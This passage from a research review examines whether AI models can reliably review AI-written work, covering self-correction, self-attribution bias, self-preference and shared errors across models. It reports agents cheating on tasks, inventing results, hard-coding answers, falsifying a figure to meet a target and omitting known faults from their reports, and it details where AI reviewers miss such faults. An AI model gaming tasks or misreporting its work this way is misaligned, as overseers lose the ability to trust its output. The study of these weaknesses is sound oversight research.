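Zhou and colleagues also found that a stronger worker's mistakes are harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound. All these models are well behind current ones and the exact rates will have changed, but the pattern held when Zhou and colleagues tried the much larger Qwen3-235B.

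Those catch rates greatly affect the gap. In the example of 1,000 jobs, with the reviewer's false alarms unchanged, a recall of 68% would raise the share of sound work from 95% to 98.2%. A recall of 17% would raise it only to 95.4%, which is hardly enough to justify the review.

Shortcuts probably vary in the same way, although Zhou and colleagues did not test any. A reviewer can see what is wrong with the hard-coded 118.40 without knowing how to calculate the tax. An invented experimental result is much harder to check because the number may be plausible, and the only way to be sure is to run the experiment, which the agent avoided doing. The most conspicuous shortcuts are therefore likely to show the largest gap between judging and doing, and they are also the ones people tend to use as examples.

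Difficulty can't be the whole reason for shortcuts, because agents often took the ones that Prasad and colleagues planted even though they were optional. Cheating was also least common on the task where the data contained no pattern and no honest method could do well. Six of the seven models cheated there in fewer than 25% of runs. If agents cheated mainly because they couldn't succeed honestly, cheating should have been most common on that task, although it also offered less to exploit.

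### What training changes

The most direct evidence on training comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tested whether small open models act on their own moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson gave each model a situation twice, in separate conversations, first as the person who had to choose what to do and then as a reader who had to say which of that person's options was right.

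In one situation, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, requires an average below 30. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. Inventing a figure to meet a target is very close to taking a shortcut, although here the model chose from a short list of options and did no actual work.

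Reblitz-Richardson looked mainly at situations in which OLMo-3 sometimes chose the wrong option. In 19% of these, the model usually acted against its own judgement, compared with 10% of the same situations without the pressure. The difference in matched situations was about 10 points (uncertainty range 0 to 19). The effect of the pressure was 5.4 points (range 2.1 to 8.6) on a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave each option.

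Comparing models is more informative. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its judgement, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built on the same Llama-3.1 weights, showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Both models had the same initial training on large amounts of text and differed only in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. We would expect this result if the later training causes the gap, and it is difficult to explain by saying that judging is inherently easier than acting.

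This evidence does not show that rewards for passing scores caused the gap. In OLMo-3, the gap was already there after the model had learned from example answers and before any reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Reinforcement learning widened it slightly at most. None of this tested cheating on code, so a different training stage may matter there.

Rewards can also affect how the worker behaves. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models in simple simulated worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes got worse.

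Rewards for good answers can also affect the reviewer. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training in reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems but were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. That is a loss of judgement, whereas a smaller gain from review could simply result from having fewer mistakes to catch. It suggests that training the worker also changes the reviewer, although the simplest version of the training account assumes it doesn't.

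### Would asking the worker help?

Some of the gap in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment comes from how he prompted the model. It could reason before giving a judgement, but when acting it had to answer immediately with a single letter. On his probability measure, the wrong option was 18 points more likely when the model acted than when it judged, and still 12 points more likely in the versions without pressure. Most of the gap therefore came from the change of role and the lack of a chance to reason, and the rest from the pressure.

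When Reblitz-Richardson had OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reason about what was at stake before acting, both models acted more in line with their own judgement. The same amount of reasoning about an unrelated, non-moral task had less effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered. This supports the idea that the worker goes wrong partly because it never considers what is at stake.

Reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule even in situations where doing so would harm someone who was not present. So a coding agent whose only written rule is that all tests must pass might not become any more honest by reasoning about the stakes.

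*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the gap between what models judge to be right and what they do "widens sharply" when they work as autonomous agents. It bases this on stress tests with conflicting goals or social pressure. Such tests change several things at once, including the length of the history, the pressure and whether anyone asks for a judgement, so they can't show which one widens the gap.

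The idea that an agent takes shortcuts because it never asks itself whether they are cheating has weaker support when the shortcuts are real. Prasad and colleagues had a model read the runs that both of their judges labeled as cheating and look for signs that the agent was aware of it. The model found such signs in at least 88.4% of these runs for six of the seven agents, and in all of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the seventh agent, Kimi K2.5, it found no sign of awareness in 47.1% of 34 runs. However, "awareness" is a broad label that doesn't require the agent to question the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its cheating runs and explicitly questioned it in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented it as a success in 43.2% and explicitly questioned it in 34.7%.

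So most of these agents had at least noticed something and submitted the work anyway. Making them label each experiment as valid or invalid did not stop the cheating either. This is close to the test proposed above, because these tasks had an honest solution. Greenblatt's experience was different because he asked about finished work, and he got honest answers, so asking seems to change a model's reports more than its behavior.

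That leaves training as the most likely main cause of the shortcuts, at least where the worker could have done the job without them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody seems to have trained one base model in two ways and measured how often each version takes shortcuts and how often a new instance of that version rejects them.

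## Does reviewing in a new conversation make a model stricter?

A new conversation probably makes a model stricter when it scores work it has just done. The one direct comparison on finding planted errors showed no clear difference between a new conversation and the old one. All of these experiments used wrong sums, failing patches, insecure code or risky actions on a computer, rather than shortcuts that a model had taken unprompted.

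### Asking for a second look

Early research looked at the simplest kind of review, in which the model checks its answer in the same conversation. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then use the review to answer again, with no outside help.

GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after a second, a net loss of 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5 lost little accuracy on mathematics, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options on that test often look somewhat relevant, so being asked to review its answer may have led the model to pick a different one.

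Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%.

Accuracy fell because the reviewer judged correct answers to be wrong. Missing an error leaves accuracy unchanged, so leniency alone can't explain the drop. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a mathematics problem, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

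Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to mathematics problems. This was less accurate than taking a majority vote among the same number of answers written independently. After one round of debate, which took six responses in all, the copies got 83.2% of the problems right, compared with 85.3% for a vote among six answers. After a second round they got 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote among nine.

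Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. But a model might be able to recognise an error and still fail to look for it in its own text. If so, moving the text to a new conversation should help.

### The same error in a different place

Chat software passes a conversation to the model as one long text, with labels showing which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. A researcher can therefore put the same error under either label and see whether the model treats it differently.

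*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether 14 open models, none with later training in long reasoning, would correct the same error in a user's message and in their own reply. In one version of an example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The model corrects the user at some length in the first version, but ends its reply without correcting the error in the second.

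The three sets of problems were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted mistake in the working, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. The table gives the average share of problems that the models ended up answering correctly.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
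|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

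So these models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they let stand. However, nobody asked them to review anything. In the second version, the model had to interrupt its own reply and contradict it, which is harder than answering a question about finished work. Every problem also contained an error, so the test can't measure false alarms, which caused the damage in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

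Tsui found two ways to reduce the blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included mistakes and corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

The second remedy fits Tsui's explanation of the blind spot. In the training sets for ordinary chat models, a typical answer contains no "wait", "but" or "however", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two sets that reasoning models wrote, a typical answer contains between 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% is probably too high for them.

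Tsui also searched two small models for a pattern of activity that differs between text labelled as the user's and text labelled as the model's. Shifting this pattern towards "user" while Llama-3.1-8B processed its own error raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 31.4%. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. The label therefore has a causal effect, but the shift recovered less than half of the difference. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the pattern, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

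These results all concern errors planted in the model's reply. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. In this setup, which is close to fresh-instance review, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the planted errors in school mathematics, but from 9.9% of its own errors in a harder collection, or 12.4% without the olympiad-level problems. Some of those successes may have come from having a second attempt at the problem.

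A new conversation can't help much when the model believes the wrong answer. Shortcuts may be different. An agent that writes a line returning 118.40 hasn't miscalculated anything, and most of the agents in Prasad and colleagues' experiments showed some awareness of the shortcuts they took. If the model already knows what is wrong with the line, reviewing it is more like checking "1 + 1 is 3" than checking an answer to an olympiad problem it can't solve, though this is only an argument by analogy.

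### Correcting an error without mentioning it

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, but asked the model for a review. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and told it to audit its reasoning and identify anything wrong. In the other versions of the test, they also repeated the wrong step, character for character, as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the system's memory.

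The test measured how often the model named the wrong step and rejected it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside labels increased this rate by a statistically significant amount, and the largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on mathematics rose from 53.3% to 93.3% when the wrong step appeared as a user's message.

Repeating the step also draws attention to it, which alone could explain the increase. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning. That added 6.7 points, which could be chance, while labelling the copy as memory had an effect of 46.7 points. Telling the model to distrust itself did not help either. Qwen2.5-72B identified the faulty step in 16.7% of cases after the ordinary request, and in 3.3% after a warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors.

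The models often worked out the right answer anyway and gave it at the end without mentioning the wrong step. The labels therefore had little effect on final answers but a large effect on what the models told the user. The second effect is still useful to someone overseeing an agent. Greenblatt's models similarly left known faults out of their reports.

The samples were small, at 30 tasks for each combination. Chen and colleagues also kept only tasks on which the model had at first let the planted error pass, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Models that already named most of the errors when asked had little room to improve with a new label. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 named every error wherever it appeared.

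### Scoring work the model has just done

Users usually ask for a review to find out whether a finished piece of work is good enough. Khullar and colleagues studied this case. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They test for this bias by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appears in the conversation.

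They used three formats. In the invoice example, they would work like this:

- **Same turn:** the user asks for the function and a score for it, and the model gives both in one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the model writes the function, and the user's next message asks for a score. The confessions described earlier also follow the model's answer in this way.
- **Baseline:** the user opens a new conversation, pastes in the function and asks for a score.

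The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. They rated several kinds of work:

- patches for real bugs in open-source software, which the project's own tests then marked as right or wrong
- patches with security holes, which the models had written after reading planted instructions
- actions in 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails
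- actions in a simulated office where the model could leak confidential documents by email
- short stories, essays and multiple-choice answers.

The bug-fix ratings can be compared with a right answer, which is whether each patch worked. The AUROC fell from the 0.99 mentioned earlier, for a new conversation, to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply and 0.92 when it did so a turn later. Among the 47,500 pairs in the earlier example, the number in the wrong order would rise from 475 to 5,225 in the same reply, or 3,800 a turn later. Most of the drop came from higher scores for failing patches, which a review is supposed to catch, while scores for working patches moved less.

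An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for predicting test results from reading code, which suggests that the failing patches were easy to recognise. The fall might be larger or smaller for subtler faults. Because the tests decided which patches were correct, a patch that passed them by a trick would have counted as correct.

The insecure patches resemble shortcuts more closely, because the model had done something it should have refused to do. Khullar and colleagues put unsafe requests, such as one for a database query open to attack, in code comments that appeared to come from a maintainer. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked whether each patch should be approved. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. Because all of these patches were insecure, the result doesn't show how often the stricter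 format would reject good ones.

In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as something the model had just done. Large swings in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 forerunner of the paper, reports a milder average effect. After experimenters forced them to click a phishing link, models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

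### Is it the label or the authorship?

Telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote the code seems to make little difference to its review. Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about the author. The average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The model did become lenient when the patch appeared in one of its own turns in the conversation.

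When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating a patch's risk, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. This is a little surprising because Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models. But Tsui's models had to notice an error and recover from it, and a model can notice an error in a patch and still score the patch generously.

The bias was strongest when the model really had written the patch, so the placement of the text does not fully explain it. In an example from Khullar and colleagues, the AUROC fell as described above when GPT-5 rated its own patches, but stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches in the same formats. This comparison also changes the judge, as they note in the plot's caption, so Sonnet 4 might simply be less prone to the bias. Better evidence comes from a larger comparison in which each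 model rated its own patches and those of several others, and the inflation was concentrated on its own.

This matters to developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples. If another model wrote the examples, the same-session format may match the baseline in testing but do worse when the model reviews its own work.

The pattern was less regular outside code. One test used essays the models had not written and measured how much their ratings changed when the format presented an essay as their own. Seven of the ten models in the results table became harsher on average, even though Khullar and colleagues describe lenient shifts as more common. They expected weaker results in this test because the models were not judging their own work.

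A fresh instance could still be lenient towards its own model's work for another reason, such as rating its style highly. When a reader later asked about this, Khullar and colleagues compared the baseline scores for code correctness and found little sign that models rated their own patches more generously than other models' patches. If that holds more widely, a new conversation removes most of the leniency. They describe the problem as relatively easy to avoid by moving the work to a new context.

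Their conversations were very short, though. In the previous-turn format, the experimenters usually inserted the finished patch as the model's earlier reply and then asked for a score, so the conversation contained no failed attempts, test output or long exchange with a user. A model reviewing its own work on a real job has all of these, and that history could have a larger or smaller effect than the label alone.

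### Looking for planted errors

Song compared the two kinds of review more directly and got a weaker result. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the experiment's 30 artifacts, which were short programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. One of the planted errors made a function count Saturday as a working day. The same model then looked for errors under four conditions.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Problems reported per artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
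|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Artifact only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation | Full history | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation with the request | Artifact and original prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, repeated | Full history and first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Song calculated F1 for each artifact and then averaged the scores.

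In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that reviewing in a new conversation, which the paper calls Cross-Context Review, beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in each of three runs. Song withdrew much of this in the second version. Cross-Context Review came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, and its F1 was 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. The original significance tests used only the first run.

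Song also found that 92% of the error descriptions from the third run of ordinary same-session review appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. The agent running the experiment may have copied real findings into the script or may have written the descriptions itself, and no raw output survives to show which. Song excluded the run, which had by far the lowest score of the three.

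The main result depends on that exclusion. With the doubtful run included, a new conversation has a statistically significant advantage over a single same-session review (p = 0.043). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equal. Without the run, p rises to 0.26. The advantage over a repeated same-session review remained significant (p = 0.004). The model also reviewed in English in the new conversation and in Korean in the old one, and the software that matched findings to the planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, so the choice of language could have helped or hurt the fresh reviewer.

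The fresh reviewer raised about one fewer objection per artifact than the single same-session review, so by that measure it was less strict. Both found an average of 1.4 of the five planted errors, but the fresh reviewer raised an average of 3.1 other objections, compared with 4.2 in the same-session review. Some of these other objections may have been correct, because the artifacts could have contained real errors that nobody had planted.

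Song does not say in which session the errors were planted. If the history had shown the errors being planted, the same-session reviewers could have looked up the answers and would surely have found more than 28.3% of them. More likely, the errors were planted elsewhere, and these reviewers had the history of an artifact that did not yet contain them. Either way, the errors were inserted deliberately, so no reviewer had to recognise a mistake it had made in good faith or defend a decision that had led to it.

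In one small example with real mistakes, Song had new sessions review a draft of the paper itself. The first found 15 errors, and a later session that concentrated on the references found 10 more, including invented co-authors. The published first version still contained the false claim about all three runs and two figures credited to Tsui that are not in Tsui's paper. A reviewer with only the manuscript would have had trouble catching these errors, because checking them required the results of each run and Tsui's paper.

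### How both results can hold

Khullar and colleagues found a clear benefit from a new conversation, while Song found little or none over a single review. But they asked the models for different things. Khullar and colleagues asked for a score or a decision, and a lenient model can give a higher score. Song asked for a list of problems, and a model will usually list some whether or not the conversation is new. Song's same-session reviewers raised more than four unmatched objections per artifact, so they were evidently not reluctant to criticise.

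The reviewers in Song's experiment also faced planted errors. Khullar and colleagues found that, for code patches, most of the bias disappears when the model did not write the work. On their account, Song should have found little difference, which is roughly what Song found.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the large effects that both Tsui and Chen and colleagues found with planted errors. But in Tsui's test the model had to contradict itself without being asked, and in Chen and colleagues' test it had to single out one step in a chain of its own reasoning. A user who points to a finished patch and asks for an opinion removes both obstacles. The model may still be lenient towards work it really did, which only Khullar and colleagues' experiment could detect. Nobody has tested this by varying all of these factors in one experiment.

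Another difference is that Khullar and colleagues' baseline reviewers saw the request, a bug report that the patch was meant to fix, whereas Song's fresh reviewers saw only the artifact. Without the history, Song's fresh reviewers caught 13% of the errors that depend on where the artifact would be used, compared with 18% for the single same-session review. But the missing request can't be the main reason for Song's result, because fresh reviewers who received it had a lower F1 (23.8%) than those who didn't, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

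This result is not a good reason to withhold the request from a reviewer, because the errors in Song's study were mostly visible in the artifact itself, such as a wrong number or a contradiction, unlike the missing refunds in the invoice example.

Chance may also account for part of the disagreement. Song's scores for the fresh reviewer varied by more than 13 points from one run to the next, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points.

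Reviewing an agent's shortcut is more like Khullar and colleagues' experiment than Song's, since the work is the model's own and the user wants to know whether to accept it. A fresh instance given the request and the work is therefore likely to be stricter than the instance that did the work. How much stricter is uncertain, and the gain may be small for blatant shortcuts, because o3 and the models Greenblatt studied often admitted to theirs in the original conversation when asked.

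## Do copies of one model miss the same errors?

Two copies of a model probably miss more of the same errors than two different models do. But different models share many mistakes too, so a model from another company is only a partly independent reviewer. The experiments on this question used exam questions, chat replies, news summaries and planted errors, and none tested shortcuts.

Shared training could lead a copy to accept another copy's bad work in two ways. It may favour a text because the text resembles what it would have written, or it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the other copy and accept the same wrong answer. Many of the early experiments could not separate these two causes.

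### A taste for familiar text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text written by any copy of itself over equally good text from elsewhere. Unlike self-attribution bias, it depends on the text itself, so moving the text to a new conversation doesn't remove it.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that leading models rated their own output above text that human readers thought equally good. They also trained models to recognise their own output almost perfectly. A model's preference for its own text increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise that text. This suggests that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

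Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that models favour whatever is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of n pieces w₁ … wₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P_θ(wᵢ | everything before wᵢ) )

If the model gave every piece a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model picked pieces to which it gave a high probability.

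Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models without knowing which model wrote which. Eight of those models then judged the same pairs. Wataoka and colleagues defined a judge's bias as

bias = P(judge agrees with the person | person preferred the judge's reply) − P(judge agrees with the person | person preferred the other reply)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other one. The difference, a bias of 0.52, was the highest of the eight models. Three weaker models were slightly biased against their own replies. But people had preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. In the other 278, the two replies may have been closer in quality, which would make any judge agree with people less often.

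Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity in six open models. Four of them favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply. So a judge may favour its own work without recognising it. The researchers could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, so the explanation is untested on the model with the strongest bias.

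If familiarity causes the bias, removing the worker's name from the text won't make a fresh copy neutral. The copy has the same weights, so wording that was familiar to the worker will usually be familiar to the copy too.

### When the preference is deserved

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, general-knowledge and programming problems, where they could check which answer was correct. Each of eleven open models compared its own answers with those of seven other models. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first or last.

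Models that were better at the problems preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer out of two mathematics answers, exactly one of which was correct, it was right 96.6% of the time.

But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it preferred its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answers.

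The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly and always prefers its own answer when it is right. If it also prefers its own answer on four of the five questions it got wrong, about 96% of its votes for itself are still correct. That model can be good enough for choosing the better of two answers, but not for catching mistakes, because it missed four out of five.

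### A baseline for hard questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a problem with treating figures like the 86% as evidence of self-preference. To find undeserved self-preference, researchers select questions that the judge answered wrongly. These are mostly questions that the judge finds hard, so it is also likely to judge the answers badly, no matter who wrote them.

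Suppose a judge has calculated that a train arrives at 4:10, when the correct answer is 4:40. It then sees both answers and votes for 4:10. It may be favouring its own work, or it may be guessing. It may also have repeated the miscalculation, in which case it would have voted for 4:10 even if another model had written that answer. These tests count all three cases as self-preference because the wrong answer is always the judge's own.

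Roytburg and colleagues separated them by changing who wrote the wrong answer. For each question that the judge got wrong, they found another model that had also got it wrong, put that model's answer in place of the judge's and asked the judge to vote again. The self-preference on question x is then

Δs(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) − s(x, o_K, o_R)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for a wrong answer over the better answer, o_R. The judge compares o_R with its own wrong answer, o_J, in one vote and with the other model's wrong answer, o_K, in a second. If it chooses o_J over o_R as often as it chooses o_K over o_R, the average difference is zero.

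| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general knowledge | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

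(The middle column is the first figure minus the difference. These are average vote probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 86%.)

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, including those by Panickssery and Chen. Only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant, and the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's.

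The remaining self-preference is mostly in the larger models. Seven of 11 judges still showed significant self-preference on general knowledge, compared with two of 11 in mathematics. Some of the null results are weak evidence because good models make few mistakes to test judges on. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had only 50 usable mathematics questions. Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the baseline applied, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning increased harmful self-preference in some Qwen models.

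Two wrong answers can differ in plausibility, so the swapped answer is an imperfect control. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only swapped answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and got similar results.

The reanalysis clears many models of favouring their own work, but that doesn't make them better reviewers, since a fresh copy would still approve the same wrong answer whichever model wrote it. The remedy depends on the cause. If a model favours its own style, its work needs a reviewer with a different style. If it doesn't know the answer, its work needs a reviewer that does, or a check that doesn't rely on knowing it, such as running the code.

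### Different models, same wrong answers

A reviewer from another company helps only if it has knowledge that the worker lacks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice results for 71 models from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would be a poor measure of shared errors, because good models agree on most questions by being right.

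When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among each question's three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

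Some of this agreement comes from faulty exam questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same option, and in six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. The paper adds that the answer key is usually right, so faulty questions can't explain most of the agreement.

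More recent models still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and each was right only 75% of the time, a majority of them would be right on about 98% of questions. For 98.4% of the questions in the paper, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

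Shared errors also distort judging. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This exaggerated the accuracy of weaker models, because they got credit for every mistake they shared with the judge. The exaggeration was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The method also underrated models that were better than the judge, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge had erred.

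### Do judges favour models that think like them?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that accurate models would not score highly on merely for being accurate. Their measure, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

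The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are both torn between A and B count as similar even if one ends up choosing A and the other B. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. For example, if both give it 80% on questions with four options, they would agree 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ_p is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

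Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong, with no answer key. They measured the accuracy of the 39 with a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

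All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The relationship weakened after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, but it remained significant for every judge, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't remove the bias if that model makes similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. All of this evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, as the researchers acknowledge, so it may not apply to reviews of long pieces of work.

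Neither Goel nor Kim measured how often two copies of the same model agree on an error, which we would need to know to choose between a fresh copy and an outside reviewer.

### A second copy or an outside reviewer?

Song (2026) made this comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using Claude's 30 artifacts from the earlier experiment and their 150 planted errors. Song added OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash as outside reviewers. Their reviews and the earlier ones totaled 900 sessions. Song excluded the 30 same-session reviews of doubtful origin and 14 outside reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output, leaving 856.

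All the reviewers in the table saw only the artifact. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of any single reviewer, at about 32%, but this was not significantly better than the 28.6% for a fresh copy of Claude. The differences were larger when Song combined two reviews of each artifact and counted the errors that either one found.

| Reviews of each artifact | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by a fresh copy of Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
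| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by fresh copies of Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by a fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

(A failed session left one artifact, with its five errors, out of the last row.)

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two fresh copies did, with a 95% range of 6.7 to 22.0 points. One review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by fresh copies of Claude.

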